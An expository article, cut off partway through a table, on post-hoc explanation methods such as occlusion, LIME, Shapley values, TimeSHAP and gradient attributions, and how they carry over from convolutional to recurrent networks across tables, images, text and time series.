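# Explaining recurrent and convolutional neural networks after training: which post-hoc methods transfer across architectures and data types

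## Recurrent and convolutional networks, their inputs, and what a post-hoc explanation is

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, which are set by training on examples. The trained network gives an output for any new input, such as a diagnosis for a scan or a star rating for a review, but inspecting the weights reveals very little about why it gave a particular output. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's behaviour produced without changing or retraining the model. The most common kind scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output, so a doctor can see which region of the scan mattered, or a developer can see which words of the review did.

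Much of the early work on post-hoc explanation methods concerned convolutional networks for image recognition, and interest in explaining text networks grew later, according to *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019). Many text networks are recurrent, which means they process a sentence word by word. Whether a method developed for convolutional networks also works on recurrent ones depends on what each kind of network computes and what inputs it takes.

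### Convolutional layers

The basic operation of a convolutional network is a weighted sum over a small patch of the input. A filter, or kernel, is a small grid of weights, say three by three. The layer places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products and writes the result at the corresponding place in a new grid, the feature map. Then it shifts the filter and repeats. For an image $I$ and a filter $K$ of height $h$ and width $w$, the feature map at position $(x, y)$ is

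$$F(x,y) = \varphi\Big(b + \sum_{i=1}^{h}\sum_{j=1}^{w} K(i,j)\, I(x+i,\, y+j)\Big)$$

where $b$ is a constant and $\varphi$ a nonlinear function, often the rectifier $\max(0,\cdot)$. A colour image has three channels (red, green and blue). The filter then has a separate grid for each channel, and the layer adds the three results. Most layers have many filters, each with its own feature map, and the next layer treats the stack of maps as its channels.

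A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position, so a three-by-three filter on a colour image has 27 weights whatever the size of the image. A single unit connected to every value of a 224-by-224 colour image would have 150,528. Sharing the filter also means that when an object moves across the image, its trace in the feature map moves with it. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes two drawbacks of this design. Each value in the map depends only on local information, and the network may fit even its training data poorly if the images do not behave alike at all positions.

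Pooling layers shrink the feature maps. A common version keeps the largest of the four numbers in each two-by-two block of a map and uses no learned weights. This makes the output change less when the object shifts slightly. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes that modern networks rely on pooling layers less than early ones did. Anyone who explains a network's output by tracing credit backwards has to decide whether to assign any to the three discarded numbers.

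Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, used the same operation on text. Each word enters as a vector of $k$ numbers. A filter $\mathbf{w}$ spans $h$ neighbouring words and all $k$ numbers of each, and for the window that starts at word $i$ it produces

$$c_i = f(\mathbf{w}\cdot \mathbf{x}_{i:i+h-1} + b).$$

The filter slides only along the sentence because it covers whole rows of the sentence matrix. *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) explains that this makes sense because each row stands for a discrete symbol. For a sentence of $n$ words and a window of $h$ words, the feature map is a list of $n-h+1$ numbers, of which Kim kept only the largest. With 100 filters for each of three window lengths (three, four and five words), a sentence of any length is reduced to 300 numbers, which a final layer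 uses to compute the class probabilities. Word order matters only within a window, because taking the maximum discards its position in the sentence.

### Recurrent layers and the LSTM

A recurrent network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In a plain recurrent layer, the hidden state at step $t$ is $h_t = g(W_{hh}h_{t-1} + W_{xh}x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the current input, $g$ is a nonlinear function such as tanh, and the weight matrices $W_{hh}$ and $W_{xh}$ are the same at every step. Training passes the error signal backwards through all the steps, and in a plain layer this signal tends to vanish or explode. When it vanishes, the network learns mostly from the most recent inputs.

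Long short-term memory (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, eases the problem with a second vector, the cell state, to which every step adds something. Gates, which are units with values between 0 and 1, multiply the signals that enter and leave the cell. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, set out the standard equations, which read as follows with $h_t$ for the hidden state and tanh as the activation function:

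$$\begin{aligned}
z_t &= \tanh(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z) && \text{cell input}\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
c_t &= i_t \odot z_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1} && \text{cell state}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{hidden state}
\end{aligned}$$

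Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The input gate scales what the current word adds to the cell state, the forget gate scales how much of the old cell state stays, and the output gate scales how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state.

With an empty cell at the start, substituting the cell equation into itself gives the final cell state as a sum over words:

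$$c_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(\prod_{s=t+1}^{T} f_s\Big)\odot i_t \odot z_t.$$

Every later forget gate in the sentence thus multiplies what a word adds to the cell. At a forget value of 0.9, 12 per cent of that contribution remains after twenty further steps; at 0.99, 82 per cent remains. The gates and the cell input at step $t$ also depend on $h_{t-1}$, and so on all the earlier words. A word like "not" may therefore exert much of its influence through the gates of the words that follow it, so the terms of this sum can't simply be read as the credit due to each word.

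Convolutional networks are still very common in computer vision and image processing, according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). There is less evidence that LSTMs are still widely used. *Network Level Evaluation of Hangup Susceptibility of HRGCs using Deep Learning* (2025), an engineering paper on level crossings where vehicles can get stuck, describes them as widely used for turning one sequence into another, but only in passing and without usage figures. In language processing, transformers, in which each word draws directly on the other words in its context, had almost entirely replaced recurrent networks by 2024, according to *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024). However, a transformer's computing time grows with the square of the text's length, and this has renewed interest in recurrent networks. Mamba and RWKV are recurrent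 language models that generate text with a fixed amount of memory and in time proportional to its length, and Paulo and colleagues reported that they predicted text about as well as transformers of equal size. xLSTM, an extension of the LSTM, also came out of this renewed interest.

### Table columns, pixels and words

In a table, each column has a fixed meaning. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit records. Each input is the same item of the record for every applicant, so its score can be understood on its own. The columns could come in any order, and a column's average over all applicants is an obvious substitute for a missing value.

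The pixel in row 40, column 60 may belong to a dog in one photograph and to the sky in the next, and its brightness alone is almost no help in telling which. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, which is why small filters work. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how a network's early layers detect edges and corners, which deeper layers combine into parts of objects. Many explanation methods therefore score superpixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels.

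A network can only process numbers, so each word is represented by a vector called an embedding. Words with similar uses get similar vectors. Kim used embeddings of 300 numbers from earlier work on 100 billion words of news text. In these, the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good", presumably because the two words fit the same places in a sentence. After further training on film reviews, the nearest neighbour was "terrible". Words with similar vectors can therefore differ in meaning, and almost all points in the space correspond to no word at all. The individual numbers in an embedding also mean nothing to a reader, so the usual practice is to compute a score for each number and add these into one score per word, letting positive and negative scores cancel.

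Sentences also differ from tables in that their order matters. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same embeddings but mean different things. Time series, such as hourly readings from several sensors, have both the fixed columns of a table and the order of a sentence.

### Attribution, baseline and completeness

Some models, such as a short decision tree, are simple enough for people to follow without a separate explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) uses the term post-hoc explainability for work on models that are not transparent by design. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) points out that post-hoc methods do not change the model, so they cannot lower its accuracy, and that an investigator can still apply them after a failure. It also reports the standing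 objection that these methods may give false explanations of models that were not built to be explained.

An attribution assigns each input feature a score for how much that feature contributed to one output. Sundararajan and colleagues define it relative to a baseline, the input that represents absence. Given a model $F$, an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and a baseline $x'$, the attribution is a list $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$. The scores form an attribution map when laid out over the pixels, words or time steps, and many papers call this a saliency map. The definition uses a baseline because people who blame an event on one cause compare what happened with what would have happened without that cause.

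An attribution satisfies completeness if the scores account for the whole change in the output:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i = F(x) - F(x').$$

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts four stars for the sentence "The movie was very good." If the output at the baseline is zero, an attribution of three to "good", one to "very" and nothing to the other words is complete. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer using fixed rules for dividing it, has the same property, called conservation. Its scores sum to the output itself, except for what the layers' constant terms and a small stabilising number absorb.

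Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. For example, let $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$. The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues propose, accumulates the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input and attributes the entire increase to $x_1$, the smaller value that limits the output. The Shapley–Shubik method switches the features from baseline to input one at a time, averages over all orders, and attributes half of the increase to each feature. Both results satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either seems somewhat subjective.

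### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computes, and plausible to the extent that it matches what people consider relevant. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that confusing the two does harm, and give the example of a judge who receives a model's prediction of reoffending with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. They also describe a hypothetical system whose unfaithful explanations help users. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong, so users trust the model at the right times and perform better, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the output. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness, since people who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model.

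Attribution maps also rely on the assumption that parts of the input contribute independently of one another. This assumption fits an LSTM poorly, because its gates multiply signals from different words. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be strictly faithful, since an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They ask instead how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses this graded view, along with the distinction itself. Researchers estimate the degree of faithfulness by deleting features, retraining the model or randomising its weights, but they disagree about what each procedure measures.

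### Access to the model and the meanings of transfer

Camburu divides explanation methods into those that only query the model and those that need to know its architecture. Madsen and colleagues make a finer distinction between methods that need gradients (the rates at which the output changes with each input value) and methods that need every weight and operation.

A method that only queries the model changes the input, runs the model again and compares the outputs. It works on a decision tree as well as on an LSTM, but blanking out each word of a $T$-word sentence in turn takes $T$ extra runs. Camburu also warns that such methods can pick up correlations between inputs and outputs that do not reflect the model's inner workings. Basic gradient methods work on any differentiable network and need one forward and one backward run. LRP takes equally little computation but needs a rule for every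 type of layer, so it cannot be used on a network with a new type of layer until somebody writes a rule for it.

When researchers claim that a method transfers to recurrent networks, they may mean only that it runs there. They may also mean that it keeps its formal properties, such as completeness, or that its explanations still score well in tests of faithfulness. The evaluation paper by Arras and colleagues discusses an earlier comparison that ran LRP on recurrent networks by using ordinary gradients wherever two signals multiply. This produced scores but broke conservation, and Arras and colleagues judged the results for recurrent networks inconclusive. Conservation alone would not have guaranteed faithful explanations, since a rule that gives a gate half the credit and a rule that gives it none both conserve the sum.

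Anyone who moves a method to a new data type must decide again what counts as a feature, what counts as its absence, and how to pass credit through the layers. A feature may be a column in a table, a superpixel in an image, or a word in a text. In a time series, it may be a sensor, a time step, or one sensor at one time step.

Absence is harder to represent in text than in images. A black image is a valid input to an image network, and most people would accept it as showing nothing. The usual counterpart for text is a vector of zeros, which corresponds to no word. Sundararajan and colleagues defend this choice on the ground that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, which makes zero the limiting case of unimportance. But a zero vector may be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output on such an input may be arbitrary. Deleting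 the word instead moves every later word forward by one place and can also produce a sentence unlike any in training. In an LSTM, even when $x_t = 0$, the gates still take values from $h_{t-1}$ and the constants, and the cell state still changes.

A convolutional layer consists mainly of weighted sums, and a natural way to divide credit for a sum is to give each term a share in proportion to its size. An LSTM also contains products. If a gate at 0.5 multiplies a signal of 0.8, the result is 0.4, and setting either factor to zero removes all of it. Assigning credit by removal would therefore give each factor credit for the full 0.4.

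## Perturbing the input: occlusion, LIME and Shapley values on tables, images and text

Perturbation methods score parts of the input by switching them off. Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values differ in which combinations of parts they switch off and in how they turn the resulting outputs into scores. They can disagree even when the input has only two words. Suppose a sentiment model gives 0 to an empty text, −0.1 to "not", 0.8 to "good" and −0.6 to "not good". The task is to divide the −0.6 between the two words.

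### Occlusion

Occlusion switches off one feature at a time. If $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input $x$ with a baseline value in place of feature $i$, the attribution is

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}).$$

Removing "not" leaves "good", so "not" scores −0.6 − 0.8 = −1.4. Removing "good" leaves "not", so "good" scores −0.6 − (−0.1) = −0.5. The two scores sum to −1.9, about three times the output, so occlusion does not satisfy completeness. Occlusion includes the words' full joint effect in both scores, just as scoring a gate and its signal by removal assigns the full product to each. An input with $d$ features takes $d+1$ runs of the model.

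Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. For a picture of a Pomeranian, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. When the face was covered but the ball was still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to the lettering, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel.

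An occlusion map depends on the size of the area covered. *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding* (2021) notes that covering a single pixel has a negligible effect. It masked rings five pixels wide, because the bent images of distant galaxies appear at a typical distance from the centre of a lens. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduces a different explanation method, compared squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and judged 35 a good compromise between sharp and smooth maps. Moving a square of that size across a 224-by-224 image in steps of seven pixels requires running the network 784 times.

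Occlusion also misses evidence that occurs twice. If a photograph shows two dogs, covering either one may leave the score for "dog" unchanged, and both then get an attribution of zero. Only a method that removes several features together can detect such evidence.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) switches off random combinations of features and fits a simple model to the outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure, which runs as follows:

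1. Divide the input into parts that people can recognise, such as words or superpixels. A vector $z'$ of ones and zeros records which parts an altered input keeps.
2. Draw $N$ such vectors at random. For each, first choose how many parts to keep and then which ones.
3. Build the altered input $z$ for each vector and run the model to get $f(z)$.
4. Give each sample a weight that falls with its distance from the original, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance suited to the data and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls.
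5. Select at most $K$ parts, and find the coefficients $w$ that minimise $\sum \pi_x(z)\,(f(z) - w\cdot z')^2$. The coefficients are the attributions.

For "not good", suppose that the sample contains each possible text equally often, and that the full text has a weight of 1 and each one-word text a weight of 0.5. The empty text doesn't affect the fit, since both the model and the linear function give it 0. The best-fitting coefficients are −0.62 for "not" and 0.28 for "good". If the one-word texts also have a weight of 1, the coefficients are −0.53 and 0.37. Neither pair sums to −0.6, because a linear function without a constant can't match the model's scores for all three non-empty texts, and the weights determine how the error is distributed among them.

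LIME runs the model once for each of its $N$ samples. With 5,000 samples on a laptop, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds, while an explanation for Inception, a large convolutional network, took around ten minutes. They note that no list of present and absent superpixels can explain why a model classifies sepia photographs as "retro", and that a model that is highly non-linear even close to the input may have no faithful linear approximation. They considered LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because it weights samples by their distance from the input, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that fitting the linear model introduces uncertainty that users should not overlook.

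### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide the joint winnings of a game among its players. In an explanation, the players are the features. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$, called a coalition, are present. With $d$ features in a set $N$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

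The bracket is the change in the output when $i$ joins the coalition. The fraction is the probability that, in a random ordering of the features, exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The value is therefore the average change that $i$ makes when features are added in random order.

The two words can be added in two orders. "Not" changes the score by −0.1 if it is added first and by −1.4 if it is added second, an average of −0.75. "Good" changes it by 0.8 if added first and by −0.5 if added second, an average of 0.15. The two averages sum to −0.6, as completeness requires.

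Splitting the joint effect gives the same numbers. The two words' separate effects add up to 0.7, so their combination accounts for the remaining −1.3. Each word gets its own effect plus half of the −1.3. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026), a paper on classifiers that take both an image and a text, writes the Shapley value for two players in this form. The equal split is a convention. If "not" is read as an operator that reverses "good", it could be reasonable to assign the whole −1.3 to "not", and the outputs alone don't rule that out.

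The argument for the Shapley value is that it is provably the only rule that satisfies completeness, treats interchangeable features alike, gives nothing to a feature that never changes $v$, and gives each feature the sum of its scores when two games are added together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved a similar result for all explanations that are sums of feature effects, and named the resulting scores SHAP values. However, the proof takes $v$ as given. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, stress that the theorem does not define what it means for a feature to be absent, and that this choice often matters most.

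Computing Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for all $2^d$ coalitions of $d$ features, which is 1,048,576 outputs for 20 features. Sarpong and Commey call exact computation generally infeasible beyond 20 features. One can instead estimate the values by drawing random orderings of the features and adding them one by one, which takes about $d$ model runs per ordering. The variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of orderings.

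KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses LIME's regression with different weights. A vector $z'$ that keeps $|z'|$ of the $d$ features gets the weight

$$\pi(z') = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(d-|z'|)}.$$

With ten features, a vector that keeps one has a weight of 0.1, and a vector that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014. The empty and full inputs have infinite weight, so the linear model must match both exactly. In the example, the attributions must therefore sum to −0.6, but the one-word texts alone would give −0.1 and 0.8. These sum to 0.7, which is 1.3 too much, so the closest fit subtracts 0.65 from each and gives −0.75 and 0.15 again.

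A regression over all the vectors gives the exact Shapley values but takes as much computation as calculating them directly. In practice, KernelSHAP runs the model on a sample of vectors, so its results are estimates. If the user represents absent features with a set of background examples instead of a single baseline, the number of runs is multiplied by the number of examples.

### What these methods gain by using only outputs

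None of the three methods needs gradients, weights or a list of the model's layers. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a support vector machine, which has no layers, that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was right on 94 per cent of held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which occurs in 22 per cent of the training examples and almost always in the "Atheism" class. This was a fault in the data that could not be seen from the accuracy figure. Many users today can only query a language model through a provider's interface, so they need methods that work from queries alone.

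*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) lists LIME and SHAP as applicable to any model and any type of data. "Any model" is accurate for these two but loose for LRP, which the survey's table puts in the same category although it needs a rule for each type of layer. The formal properties of Shapley values also still hold when the architecture changes, because the proofs refer only to $v$ and not to the network's internals. An LSTM's gates complicate every method that passes credit backwards, but they don't affect these properties. Faithfulness remains in doubt because it depends on whether the model's outputs on altered inputs tell us anything about how it handles the original input.

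### What is switched off, and what replaces it

| Data | Feature | Common replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Table | One column | The column's mean; values from other rows |
| Image | A square patch or a superpixel | Grey, black or random pixels; a blur; generated content |
| Text | A word or a run of words | Nothing; a zero embedding; a placeholder word |
| Time series | A time step, a sensor or a segment | The mean of each sensor; zero; noise |

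A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels but may have only a few dozen superpixels, which makes the number of features manageable. But the segmentation limits what the explanation can reveal, because a patch that covers part of a dog and part of the lawn gets a single score. Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out the patches they removed, whereas Lundberg and Lee describe LIME as filling them with an average of neighbouring pixels. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant of occlusion that uses a square of random pixels.

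In text, a classifier that only counts words can naturally represent a missing word as a count of zero, which most words have in most documents, but a network that takes embeddings as input has no such natural value for absence.

### How the baseline changes the answer

Sarpong and Commey give an example with the model $f = x_1x_2$ and the input $(1,1)$. With a baseline of $(0,0)$, neither feature has any effect without the other, and each gets half of the output. With a baseline of $(1,0)$, the first feature does not differ from its baseline, so integrated gradients and Shapley values both attribute the whole output to the second feature. Both answers are correct, but they compare the input with different baselines.

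Their survey distinguishes three common definitions of $v(S)$. The simplest replaces the absent features with one fixed baseline. The marginal definition averages the output over many replacement values, drawn from other examples without regard to the remaining features. The conditional definition, $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S]$, averages only over values that fit the remaining features. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by the conditional average. To compute these values, they assume that the features are independent, which makes the conditional average equal to the marginal one. If they also assume that the model is linear, a single run with the absent features set to their means is enough to compute $v(S)$.

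Real features are rarely independent, so marginal replacement can combine an adult's height with a toddler's weight and run the model on a patient who can't exist. The conditional definition avoids such inputs but can give credit to a feature the model ignores. Suppose $f = x_1$, both features have a mean of zero, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. Knowing either feature then determines the output, so conditional Shapley values give each feature half of the credit. Marginal Shapley values give all of it to $x_1$, but computing them involves running the model on pairs of values that never occur.

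### Off-distribution inputs and missingness bias

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show what such inputs can do. An image classifier correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out patches that had nothing to do with the tumour, the prediction changed to "healthy", with the tumour still in view. A perturbation method would record those patches as evidence for a tumour. Sridhar and colleagues measure this missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked inputs $x'$ and on clean inputs $x$:

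$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Class}(f(x'))\,\|\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Class}(f(x))\big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the class frequencies agree. The measure treats every shift as bias, but some shift towards "healthy" is right if the masking hides tumours. Their stronger evidence is that the shift persisted when they left the central patches, where tumours are most likely, uncovered.

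A model's designer can also exploit off-distribution inputs to hide the model's use of race or gender from LIME and SHAP, according to earlier work cited by Sridhar and colleagues. If the model can detect masked inputs, it can discriminate against real applicants but give unbiased outputs whenever an explanation method queries it.

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, report a related failure. They trained models on artificial data, then added a feature at test time that tracked the output, such as a bright pixel in the corner of every image of one class. LIME and SHAP assigned importance to the new feature in tables, images and text. Tan and colleagues interpret this as the explanations rationalising the output. But exact Shapley values are zero for a feature that never changes the output, and occlusion scores are zero unless covering the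 feature changes the output. Where the pixel was assigned importance, either the estimate was noisy or the model responded to a kind of input that was absent from its training data. In the second case, the experiment itself has the off-distribution problem.

### Replies to the off-distribution objection

The most direct response is to fill the gap with something realistic. *InstaSHAP* (2025) lists generative models and blurring among the established ways to remove a feature. A generative model repaints the missing region so that the altered image looks like an ordinary photograph. *Which Modality Decides?* handles both images and text with diffusion models, which produce data by reversing a gradual corruption. It cautions that the attributions depend on how one constructs the reference.

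Infilling brings the generator's own assumptions into the explanation. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), which removes objects from scenes to see how the descriptions change, warns that the generator fills the hole according to these assumptions and may also alter the picture outside it. To check for the first problem, the paper repeated its evaluation of 19 vision-language models with a second generator of a different type, and the main gap between models and people remained. This check is worth copying, but it can't help if both generators share an assumption. Any good generator will probably restore a dog's missing ear as a dog's ear, and the ear will then score close to zero even if the classifier relied on it heavily.

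Another response is to retrain the model on masked inputs, or to train a surrogate to imitate it on such inputs. The explanation then describes the retrained model or the surrogate, so it is no longer strictly post-hoc. Some architectures can ignore masked regions by design, but this does not help explain an existing network that lacks this ability.

Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that takes less computation, MCal. It leaves the model unchanged and passes its raw class scores $z$ through a linear map, $R(z) = Wz + b$. They fit $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the model's prediction on the clean one. With $m$ classes the map has only $m^2 + m$ parameters, and the fitting problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local solution. Fitting a separate map for each proportion of masked features reduced the bias further. On brain scans,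 the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest preserved the original prediction better after the correction.

This suggests that much of the bias is a uniform shift between classes, which a linear map can undo. However, the training target is open to question because it is always the clean prediction, even when masking removed the decisive evidence and the output should change. Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on a vision transformer, a language model and boosted decision trees, but not on an LSTM, where masking a word also changes the state used to process all later words.

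### What breaks on recurrent networks

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, distinguish omission, which deletes words, from occlusion, which replaces them with zero embeddings. For each word, both methods remove every run of $N$ consecutive words that contains it, one run at a time, and average the drops in the class score. Longer runs can remove a whole phrase, such as "not good".

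Deleting a word affects convolutional and recurrent networks differently. In Kim's convolutional text network, it changes only the windows around the gap. Later words shift position, but this has no effect because the network takes the maximum over positions. In an LSTM, every later word moves one step earlier and is combined with a different hidden state. The contributions of earlier words to the cell also change, because they pass through one fewer forget gate. If that gate's value was 0.9, deleting the word increases what remains of each earlier contribution by 11 per cent, before counting any changes in other gates. The deleted word's score therefore includes a change in how much the network retains of the other words. Replacing the word with a zero embedding keeps the number of steps the same, but the gates still change the cell at that step.

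LIME's sampling fits recurrent networks poorly too. Its original version for text treats a document as a bag of words, recording only whether each word is present. Switching off "not" therefore removes every "not" in the text, and keeping a random half of the four distinct words in "the dog bit the man" may leave "dog man". The broken syntax doesn't affect a classifier that only counts words, but a recurrent network processes words in order, so LIME tests it on strings that nobody would write.

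The third difficulty is length, because the number of coalitions doubles with every additional word or time step. A record of 138 events has about $3 \times 10^{41}$ coalitions, so even a large sample covers almost none of them.

### LIMSSE: sampling substrings

Poerner and colleagues designed LIMSSE, a version of LIME for models that are sensitive to word order. It samples substrings, or unbroken runs of the original text, instead of random sets of words. For each of 3,000 samples, it draws a length from one to six words and a starting point, runs the network on that substring alone and records the output. A vector of ones and zeros marks which words of the full text the substring contains, and a linear model fitted to all the samples gives one coefficient per word.

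They tried three ways of fitting the linear model. One uses only the class the network predicts for each substring, which suits a model that returns only a label. The other two fit the raw class score or the class probability by least squares, so they also account for how strong the evidence in a substring is.

Each sample is a fragment of the original text with its word order intact, and the method needs only modest computation. A 20-word sentence has only 105 substrings of up to six words, so one could run all of them. The length limit is the method's main restriction. Two words six or more positions apart never occur in the same sample, so LIMSSE can't measure how a distant "not" changes the effect of a later word. LIMSSE came first in one of the two tests that Poerner and colleagues devised, the one in which short phrases are enough to decide the class.

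### TimeSHAP: scoring events and pruning the past

*TimeSHAP* (2020) adapts KernelSHAP to recurrent networks that read sequences of events, such as the transactions on a bank account. If one applies KernelSHAP only to the latest event, the hidden state stays fixed, and everything that the network remembers from earlier events escapes the explanation. TimeSHAP perturbs the whole sequence instead. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row per feature and one column per event, and let $B$ be a matrix of the same size that holds the average value of each feature. A vector $z$ of ones and zeros selects the events to keep:

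$$h(z) = X\,\mathrm{diag}(z) + B\,\mathrm{diag}(1-z).$$

The network reads the altered sequence from the beginning, so replacing an old event also changes the hidden states that follow it. Applying the same operation to rows gives each feature a score over the entire sequence. A further version scores single cells, each of which is one feature at one event.

TimeSHAP reduces the number of coalitions by first pruning older events. It splits the sequence into recent and older events and treats each group as one player, so there are only four coalitions to evaluate. It then moves the split further back until the Shapley value of the older group falls below a chosen threshold. After that, the older events count as a single player, and only the recent events get individual scores.

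With 32,000 samples per explanation, pruning shortened the median sequence from 138.5 events to 14 and reduced the reported variance of the attributions from 1.71 to 0.98. Fourteen events form 16,384 coalitions, which 32,000 samples can cover. In the fraud cases the network flagged, the latest event accounted for only 41 per cent of the score on average, so explaining that event alone would have missed more than half of the score.

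Pruning relies on the older events having little influence as a group, so it could discard two old events with large effects that cancel out. The replacement event is also artificial, since no customer makes a transaction that is average in every respect. The network still updates its hidden state when it processes this event.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) extends TimeSHAP to networks that give an output at every time step, such as those that monitor intensive-care patients. The extended method explains each output using all the time steps up to that point. TimeSHAP is still in use; its page on the Python Package Index (PyPI) lists support for Python versions up to 3.14.

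More recent work on time series reduces the number of players by grouping neighbouring time steps. *ShapeX* (2025) cuts a series into segments that match characteristic shapes learned from the data, and modifies the Shapley calculation so that the computation per segment grows only in proportion to the number of segments. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) forms each player from a group of sensors over a stretch of time and estimates the values from random orderings. Elaborate segmentation may be unnecessary, however. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compared eight ways of cutting a series and found that the number of segments mattered more than the method. Segments of equal length did as well as or better than the rest. Whether segments were replaced with zeros or averages usually made little difference, but where it did, averages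 worked better.

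## Gradients: from pixels to word embeddings and gated units

Perturbation methods run the model again for every altered input, whereas gradient methods score every input feature with one forward and one backward pass. However, a gradient measures only the effect of a tiny change in a feature, which can differ greatly from how much that feature contributed to the output.

### Four gradient methods

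The plain gradient method uses the partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ as the attribution of feature $i$. Many users take its absolute value or its square, which drops the direction of the effect. Gradient times input multiplies the derivative by the feature's value. In a linear model $f = \sum_i w_i x_i$, this gives $w_i x_i$, exactly the amount the feature adds to the output.

The gradients of a deep network can change abruptly between two almost identical inputs. Sarpong and Commey give this instability as a main reason for SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to copies of the input and averages their gradients. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradients along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, then multiplies each feature's average by the difference between its values in $x$ and $x'$. The last column of the table applies each method to the function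 $\tanh(3x)$ at $x = 1$, where the output is 0.995.

| Method | Attribution of feature $i$ | Forward and backward runs | Result for $\tanh(3x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$ | 1 | 0.030 |
| Gradient times input | $x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$ | 1 | 0.030 |
| SmoothGrad | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}$, with $\varepsilon_k \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$ | $n$ | 0.059 for $\sigma = 0.2$ |
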